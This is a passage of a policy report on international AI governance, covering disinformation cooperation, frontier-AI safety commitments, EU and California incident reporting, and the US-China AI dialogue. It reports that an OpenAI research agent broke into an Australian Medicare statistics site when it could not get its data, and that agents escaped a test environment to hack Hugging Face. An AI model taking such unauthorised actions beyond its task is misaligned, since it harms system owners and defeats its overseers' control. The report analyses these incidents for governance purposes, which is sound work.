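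The Trump administration objects to much of this work on free-speech grounds. *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending Biden Era Censorship Program* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025) quotes Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, calling the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign disinformation, "an un-American assault on free speech". The concern has some basis, because a government that decides which claims are false can use that power against its critics. It applies much less to exposing a foreign agency that impersonates a news channel, because showing that a Euronews logo is fake doesn't require judging anyone's opinion. The concern is harder to answer when citizens sincerely repeat the agency's story.

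China and Russia have long preferred the much broader idea of information security. In 2011, together with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, they proposed a UN code of conduct under which states would help curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability. That description could cover a truthful report on corruption, so Western governments have reason to fear that a global treaty on disinformation would help other states censor. The US government now makes a similar complaint about European rules.

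Some governments that might cooperate also run influence campaigns themselves. Russia endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration less than five months after the Moldovan election. Democracies have run such campaigns too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. A rule against deceptive foreign campaigns would restrict these governments as well as their rivals. Any government that shares its detection methods also risks helping others evade them.

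### The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism

G7 leaders created the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, before generative AI became widespread. Canada chairs it, and the EU is a full member. According to Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism Announcement on Polish Accession* (2026), Poland became an associate member in February 2026, joining Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and NATO.

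The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism issued three joint statements about foreign threats in 2025. Only the first, on 17 January, was about an influence campaign, run by the Russian broadcaster RT and the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. The other two were mainly about transnational repression, in which a government threatens or attacks its critics abroad. Canada had made that subject a priority of its G7 presidency.

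The Moldovan operation was the mechanism's first joint monitoring in real time. It covered different platforms and languages and produced evidence that several governments could accept. But none of the three joint statements dealt with Moldova, so voters got no joint public statement about it before they voted. The Moldovan authorities may have received timely private warnings.

The mechanism also trains analysts. In October 2025, more than 30 analysts from member and partner countries spent a week learning skills such as using AI detection tools and preserving evidence. The course focused on repression, but investigating influence campaigns requires many of the same skills. Shared training makes governments more likely to agree on who is behind an account, but it doesn't give them the power to remove it.

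### The EU, the Network and the UN

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has published regular reports on foreign information manipulation since 2023. Its analysts describe each incident in a common format adapted from cybersecurity, so others can compare campaigns by their methods and infrastructure. The EEAS also leads the G7 mechanism's working group on joint responses. Its reports help identify who runs a campaign and how, but the incident counts depend on where analysts look and do not measure how many people changed their minds.

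The Network of AI institutes began with the narrower technical problem of synthetic content, which is text, images, sound or video made by AI. Its early funding was for research on fake intimate images and fraud rather than political campaigns, and its joint tests did not cover disinformation.

Even a perfect method of marking AI content would solve only part of the problem. A watermark can show that a model made a video, but not whether the claims in it are false. People who run their own open-weight model may also be able to leave the mark out. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research which found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

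UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Global Principles for Information Integrity in June 2024. They call for public trust and resilience, healthy commercial incentives, public empowerment, independent media, and more transparency and research. The principles are non-binding recommendations to governments, technology companies, advertisers and others. Few governments seem to have their own strategy against disinformation. The United Nations panel cites an OECD assessment of 23 countries in which such national strategies were the exception.

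### What the United States withdrew from

In 2024 the GEC was building a network of agreements with other governments. One of them, the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Memorandum of Understanding on countering foreign state information manipulation*, dates from April of that year. Finland and the United States agreed to act in five areas: national strategies, government structures, technical capacity, work with journalists and researchers, and cooperation through international bodies. The memorandum was not legally binding, so either side could leave without breaking international law.

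The United States also used its own legal powers in September 2024, when it charged two RT employees and seized 32 internet domains used by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that runs fake news sites, according to Just Security. A year later, analysts found only limited Doppelgänger activity aimed at Moldova. The seizures may have helped, but other Russian operations were active there, so the effort may have shifted to them.

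The withdrawal happened in stages:

- In April 2025 the administration closed what remained of the GEC. Republicans in Congress had already blocked an extension of its mandate.
- In September 2025 the State Department told European countries that it was ending the 2024 memoranda, according to The Independent's *US ‘terminates agreements with Europe’ to help fight disinformation from hostile states*.
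- In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, the Freedom Online Coalition and International IDEA, which supports democratic elections.

Because of these decisions, partners lost their American contact office, a shared plan for identifying and exposing campaigns, and American participation in a centre where European officials study disinformation alongside sabotage and cyberattacks. They may also have lost intelligence, although the public record does not show how much the GEC shared.

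James Rubin, who led the GEC until December 2024, called the end of the memoranda "a unilateral act of disarmament". Darren Beattie, a senior State Department official, replied that the GEC had been a censor and "embarrassingly ineffective". In the remarks The Independent quotes, neither man says how many campaigns the centre exposed or stopped. Without such a figure, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much protection the memoranda provided.

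The United States left some cooperative efforts, but it was still listed as a member of the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism when the mechanism condemned Iranian activities in September 2025. It also led the mechanism's working group on repression with Canada that year. The mechanism's last joint statement of 2025 on an influence campaign came three days before Trump took office. The two later statements suggest that his administration would still cooperate against foreign governments that threaten people, but they do not show whether it would support another statement about deceptive speech.

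By February 2026 the United States had moved from withdrawal towards open opposition. *Trump’s Selective War on Censorship* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes plans for freedom.gov, a US government website meant to help people get around European restrictions on online content. Human Rights Watch argues that the European rules require platforms to deal with illegal content and are not censorship. The two sides would struggle to organise a joint response to a campaign on an American platform while they disagree about whether Europe's main legal tool is legitimate.

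### Is disinformation a catastrophic risk?

Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke of an "information Armageddon" in an interview with UN News, reported by Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*. She said that democracy is impossible if people cannot tell fact from fiction. On this view, the worst outcome is a society that can no longer settle what is true, rather than widespread belief in any particular lie. The panel describes one way a society could reach that point, the "liar's dividend": once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake.

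Disinformation could also make another disaster much worse. During an epidemic, false advice could persuade people to avoid treatment. During a military crisis, a fake recording of a leader could lead another government to expect an attack. In both cases a few hours of confusion might be enough, even if the campaign had no lasting effect on opinions.

A third argument concerns power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could shift to whoever has the most persuasive AI, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. If a group used that advantage to win one election and then prevented fair elections, the harm could last even after the effect of the persuasion had faded.

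However, nobody has shown that an AI-enabled influence campaign has caused harm on the scale of a deadly pandemic. Unlike a virus, a false story needs people to accept it, and it competes with other sources and with what they already believe. Rival campaigns can use the same AI models, so some of their effects may cancel out. The effects measured in the experiments shrank quickly, and many posts in the Moldovan monitoring had hardly any audience.

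Governments can restrict dangerous pathogens without limiting political debate, but treating disinformation as a catastrophe gives them a reason to suppress speech, including speech that later proves true. This risk is a good argument against giving officials broad powers to remove content, but it does not show that the danger from disinformation is small.

On present evidence, disinformation belongs beside cyber and biological misuse mainly because it could make other crises worse. The Bletchley governments said, separately, that frontier AI could amplify disinformation itself. The case for treating disinformation as a catastrophe in its own right depends on whether it could cause a lasting seizure of power or a general collapse of trust. Researchers cannot test for either outcome with a 14-minute conversation or a count of views. They would need to follow the same people through repeated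 contact with AI and compare them with similar people who had none.

Governments that disagree about censorship can still prepare for the crisis scenario. They could agree on ways to authenticate emergency messages and to check quickly with each other whether a recording of a leader is genuine. The disagreement need not stop them from taking part, because officials would be confirming who sent a message without judging anyone's opinions.

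## What do companies tell governments, and what do governments tell each other?

Companies must report some incidents and test results to the European Union and to California, but the rules don't require the authorities to warn other countries. Sharing most other evidence is voluntary. In 2026 OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and the prime minister's office didn't find out for another nine days.

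### What companies promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the main American developers as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The total had reached 20 by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments.

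Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it the company would:

- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- describe what it would do if a model reached one

A company would not develop or deploy a model if nothing could bring its risk below the threshold. Companies were to set their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Governments have not set shared thresholds, so each company still decides which risks are intolerable.

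The companies also promised to be open with the public, except when publishing information would increase the risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still give the withheld details to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI's home government is therefore that of the United States, wherever the likely victims of misuse live. Britain tests OpenAI's models but has no special claim to information under this text, and a country without a well-known AI institute is in an even weaker position. The companies set no deadline for sharing information and did not list what they would share. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this gap for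 models still in training, when a warning would leave the most time to act.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek, whose models the FBI found most often in attackers' copies of ARTEX, is not a signatory.

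METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the published frameworks have similar parts, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them to see how much they commit a company to. The 65 criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent.

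The table compares the median company with the score that a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Low scores were likely, because AI companies are being compared with industries that have had decades to develop their rules. The last column is harder to excuse, since at least one AI company has already adopted each of those practices. But the scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

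The companies' vague wording is the main problem for a government that wants to know what will happen when a model becomes dangerous. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Several judge risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry.

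In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework around regular risk reports and plans for future safety work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a single company's pause may achieve little while others continue. But the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for competition. The Seoul text does let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

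Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades the promises as written may have to rely heavily on interpretation. One remedy is to turn each promise into specific controls before the review. For example, a promise of "strong security" could become a rule that two people must approve any copying of the model's weights, and a reviewer could check the records of those approvals.

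Compliance varied widely among the 16 companies that made an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a score of at least 66 per cent. The other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The Forum's published guidance on such commitments may have helped its members, but their scores may also reflect that they are among the largest and most closely watched developers.

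### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Regulators assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, which saves signatories paperwork. Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, ITPro reported.

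The Code has a chapter on safety, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It names four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The list includes all three Bletchley domains, with disinformation as part of a wider category. A company can't ignore the fourth risk just because a rival government dislikes the subject, though negotiators drafting a declaration can.

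Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report contains the results of relevant tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the company's reasons for accepting the risk. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it may allow 15 extra business days for the full report. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

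The AI Office therefore receives far more information than companies promised any government in the Seoul commitments. But companies may remove from their reports whatever other states' national security laws require them to. If the US government classified a finding about biological weapons, an American developer might have to withhold it from the AI Office.

Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. The table includes the rules in California's frontier AI law for comparison.

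| Where | Event | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |
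| California | Such an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved. They apply even if the company only has good reason to suspect a link. A company that rarely looked for incidents would have longer to report them, so the Code also requires signatories to search police and media reports, social media and incident databases. After the first report, signatories send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

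The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A company and a regulator could disagree about whether a break-in that did little damage was "serious".

Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities within the EU. The chapter doesn't oblige the office to warn countries outside the EU. The experts who led the drafting urged the office to use what it learns from the reports in international forums, while taking care to protect trade secrets and security. They also wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

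### What California requires

California's law applies its strictest duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes promises that were voluntary at Seoul enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

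The same developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. The state could learn from these summaries about risks from a model that the public has never seen.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower. According to AGORA, a critical safety incident means one of four things:

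- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury follows
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California held that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had wanted a broader one, but the governor vetoed his earlier bill.

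OpenAI then called for a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would not obviously cover a criminal who uses a released model to do the same thing.

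The state may pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, but a foreign agency would not learn from it which models were involved in the incidents.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. They also argue that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

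### Sharing between companies

A method that defeats one company's safeguards often works against another's, so rivals have a reason to warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one member found a way of rewording requests that got past its filters for dangerous biological information, it could tell the others before attackers tried the same method on their models.

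The agreement is voluntary and private. A government gets the information only if someone decides to pass it on, and outsiders can't easily tell how often members use the agreement. It also did not include Chinese developers or most publishers of open-weight models. Competition law further limits what rival companies may discuss.

The Frontier Model Forum also works on shared terminology. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes a capability threshold, which identifies something a model can do in a particular threat scenario, from a risk threshold, which puts a number on the likelihood or severity of harm. Without this distinction, two companies could both report that a model was "below threshold" and mean different things.

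The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, offers two voluntary public formats for reporting. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and the OECD publishes the answers. That month it proposed a common format, with 29 criteria, for reporting AI incidents. Common formats make reports from different countries easier to compare, but a public questionnaire is the wrong place to disclose an unfixed weakness.

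### What stops governments from passing evidence on

Classification is often the strongest barrier to sharing findings. Officials can usually show a classified finding only to people with security clearance who need it for their work, and an ally that receives it normally needs the sender's consent to pass it on. A test result may become classified because an institute combines it with intelligence, such as the name of a group that wants the kind of help the model was tested for. Officials can sometimes avoid this by putting the test result and the intelligence in separate documents.

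Many institutes need a developer's consent to get access to its models, so they have a reason to protect its trade secrets. A report on an unreleased model can reveal its abilities, its launch date and something about how the company trained it. If an institute passed this on without permission, the company could refuse access next time. California lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

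Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a transcript in which a model correctly explains a step towards a weapon. Good test questions are sensitive too, because they reveal what experts consider the hard parts and because a developer could spoil the test by training a model on them. This is one reason to withhold private questions, as the British and American institutes did when they published their joint tests.

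| Step | Voluntary | Required | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to home government | Details under the Seoul commitments; access for testing | In California, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Trade secrets; narrow definitions |
| Developer to foreign government | Warnings to a victim; access for testing | In the EU, test results and incident reports | Security laws at home; no agreed contact |
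| Government to government | Warnings to allies; work in the Network | Nothing specific to AI models | Classification; the developer's consent; fear of leaks |

Sharing between governments has the fewest rules, since the Seoul leaders' plans for it are optional and the Network has not decided what information to withhold. A developer's home government can also stop foreigners from accessing the model itself, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

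### An invented case: dangerous biological help

Suppose an AI institute tests an unreleased model from a developer in its own country. It turns off the model's safeguards and asks 80 biology graduates to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure, 40 with the model and 40 with only the internet. The model raises the share who produce a workable plan from 7.5 per cent (3 of 40) to 30 per cent (12 of 40).

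The institute could share this finding at three levels of detail.

| | A close ally | The whole Network | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Name and exact version | A frontier model close to release | Name, at release |
| The result | 12 of 40 against 3 of 40, with results for each task | A large increase for trained users | Tests found a risk that required stronger safeguards |
| Where the model helped | The exact step | Planning laboratory work | Biology, with no further detail |
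| The test | Questions and selected transcripts | Design, number of participants and their training | The kind of test |
| Safeguards | The requests that got through, and the repair | The type of safeguard that failed | What the developer has added, in general terms |
| Timing | Within days | Within weeks, once the developer has begun repairs | When the model comes out |

With the full finding, the ally could repeat the experiment, test its own developers' models for the same ability, and ask DNA suppliers to watch for certain orders. Other Network members would know what to look for but would have to write their own questions. The public could not check the claim, though scientists and journalists could ask the developer what had changed.

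The institute has a good reason not to give everyone the ally's version. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. To use an invented figure, if each recipient has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the risk is 2 per cent when the institute tells one ally and about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹) when it tells all nine other members of the Network.

Telling nobody would also be risky. The developer can fix its own model before release, but other companies may reach the same ability within months, and some may publish their weights. The warning is therefore most useful to governments whose developers are a little behind.

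The law would do little to get this evidence to governments. In California, the finding would not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. If the developer used the model internally, it might mention the finding in a summary for the state. If the company had signed the EU's Code and launched the model in Europe, the AI Office would receive the relevant test results by the launch date, subject to any American secrecy rules. A government outside the EU, such as Kenya's or Japan's, would depend on somebody telling it.

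How much to tell the public depends on whether people can get the model. A hint that an unreleased model is dangerous does little to help attackers, because they can't use the model. The same hint about an open-weight model would direct them to one they can download, and the developer couldn't fix copies that people already had. In that case, a government might delay the announcement until DNA suppliers had tightened their checks.

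### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending and nobody had told it to break in, so this was a control failure rather than misuse. When the agent could not get the data it was looking for, it found a way to run its own commands on the server. It read internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records.

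Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents that the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
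| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened. OpenAI's email came 84 days after that date. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) attributes the date 18 July to Albanese, but the documents date the break-in a month earlier.

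Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. It found the break-in only when it reviewed records of billions of training and test runs, so a reporting deadline would not have shortened those weeks, though better monitoring might have. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion either.

A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29-day wait that followed. If the victim had been a European agency and the breach had counted as serious under the EU's Code, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 17 August. The Californian definition would probably not have covered the case, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. In September OpenAI introduced its own timetable, under which it publicly discloses incidents within six business days if it decides they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation.

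The email then went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a "daily sweep". Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government. When a company reports a break-in by its own agent, investigators need access to its logs and staff, so the company should contact a duty officer rather than a shared inbox. Australia would have to tell developers whom to call.

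Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, which was fair for the data involved, which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called "not particularly sensitive". But the rating was a poor guide to who needed to know, because this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government system. On the ninth day, a member of the minister's staff had to ask whether anyone had contacted the AI Safety Institute. Services Australia's security chief replied that the first priority had been to verify and fix the problem.

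He had also planned to ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement. Such a request makes sense while a system is still open to attack, but by then the site had been offline for three days. The silence also kept other governments from checking their own websites for similar visits.

Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, and the published timeline does not indicate that the US government warned it. Notifying Australia should have been unusually easy, since OpenAI had full records of what its agent did and the two governments are close allies. In a case of misuse, the attacker may use false accounts, the company may see only some of the requests, and police may want to keep the investigation confidential. Australia has set up a taskforce to review its procedures and is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

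## Can rival states agree on more than declarations?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. This goes further than a declaration because it gives officials a continuing task, but it doesn't limit what either country may build or release. The public accounts don't explain what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Some measures against misuse would benefit both countries even without trust between them. Binding limits on models would be much harder to agree on, since each government would have to let the other check what it was doing.

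### From the 2024 talks to the 2026 agreement

The United States and China held their first high-level discussion of the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their presidents authorised further talks. Those talks began in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

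In that account, the Americans were concerned about loss of control, so the failure shows little about whether the two governments could work together against criminals or terrorists.

In Peru that November, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks (2026). This wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could leave that decision to a person and still let AI analyse the warning data that person relies on.

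Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials were exploring an emergency channel. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

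China's commerce ministry counts a session at that month's trade negotiations as the first AI dialogue between China and the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Attaching AI to the trade talks brings in senior officials and provides regular meetings, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could stop too.

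### How the two governments describe the agreement

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The public terms come from separate accounts by the two governments. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the AI safety channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

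| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Misuse | Covered only by the word "risks" | The two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |

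Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry still wrote "AI". The difference is mostly symbolic, though it could cause trouble if someone argued that an attack with a cheap, ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

The Chinese phrase about misuse comes from Beijing's account of what Xi told Trump, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). It is closer to the Bletchley Declaration than anything in the American statements on the dialogue. But neither "misuse" nor "abuse" is defined, and the two governments could interpret them very differently. Both would probably include a gang's attack on a hospital. War on the Rocks notes that China also considers AI's risks to the security of the ruling party, so Chinese officials might include political material that American law protects.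 American officials might in turn include Chinese state hacking.

### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Nine days earlier, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

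Most of what they reportedly agreed exists only in the remarks of one side.

| Reported outcome | Who reported it | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| More cooperation on AI | Chinese government | Yes, in the Chinese account |
| More communication on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control | Xinhua, as something Xi called for | Yes, in the Chinese account |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, at a press briefing on 20 November | No |
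| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on CNBC on 20 November | No |

The Chinese entries come from The Straits Times and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The day after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account.

Trump's remark was especially surprising because in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails that might slow American companies. He now said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would agree on some guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Without those details, companies and foreign governments can't yet plan around the guardrails.

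Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that both leaders accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If China agrees with his description, this is much broader than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find it in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are "major". The understanding would not address misuse by private groups.

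The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day and issued a three-way "Declaration toward Peace". Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, fuel, the immunity of officials and nuclear war. The three governments promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If these governments can agree on so little about nuclear weapons, whose dangers they have discussed for decades, quick progress on AI would be surprising.

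The promised November exchange took place if the presidents' discussion of AI in Shenzhen counts as one, and Bessent had presented that meeting as part of the dialogue. Press reports of the summit describe no separate session of AI officials, although one may have happened in private. The presidents could have renewed a commitment, but they probably did not settle a reporting format or compare test methods in an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

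The G20 summit in Miami in December offered the two presidents another chance to meet. But the United States, as host, had asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan. It would have had to reverse that position to agree to a text on guardrails there.

### How an incident channel would work in a misuse case

Suppose a criminal gang shuts down the computers of several American hospitals. The attack comes through rented servers in China, and the gang has used a Chinese open-weight model. American officials can see both facts but don't know whether the Chinese state ordered the attack. With a working channel, they could proceed as follows:

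1. The hospitals tell a US agency, which decides that the attack meets the agreed threshold.
2. An American duty officer contacts a named Chinese counterpart and gives the time, the damage and the addresses of the servers.
3. The Chinese officer confirms receipt and asks China's military and security services whether the operation is theirs.
4. Chinese police copy the servers' records and disconnect the machines.
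5. China denies ordering the attack and sends evidence that the Americans can check.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries could open such a channel, each would need its own system for making large AI companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn another about incidents its own companies haven't disclosed. California's reporting law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so the American side of the channel would start with large gaps.

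**What is an incident?** Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

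For misuse, the threshold for using the channel works best if it is based on harm. The victim knows at once that a hospital has closed, but may need weeks to find out whether the attacker used AI, or whether an AI agent acted against its operator's wishes. If officials had to settle those questions before calling, they would call too late. With a harm threshold, they would also use the channel for some ordinary cyberattacks, which seems acceptable.

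However, a threshold based on harm would miss some useful warnings. Nobody has yet been hurt when someone steals a model's weights, or when a developer finds that a user has been planning a biological weapon. The two governments could let officials report such cases voluntarily, with less detail.

Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI institutes or new regulators. Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both states. The channel therefore needs both technical staff and a quick route to leaders, since an engineer can interpret server records but can't speak for the army.

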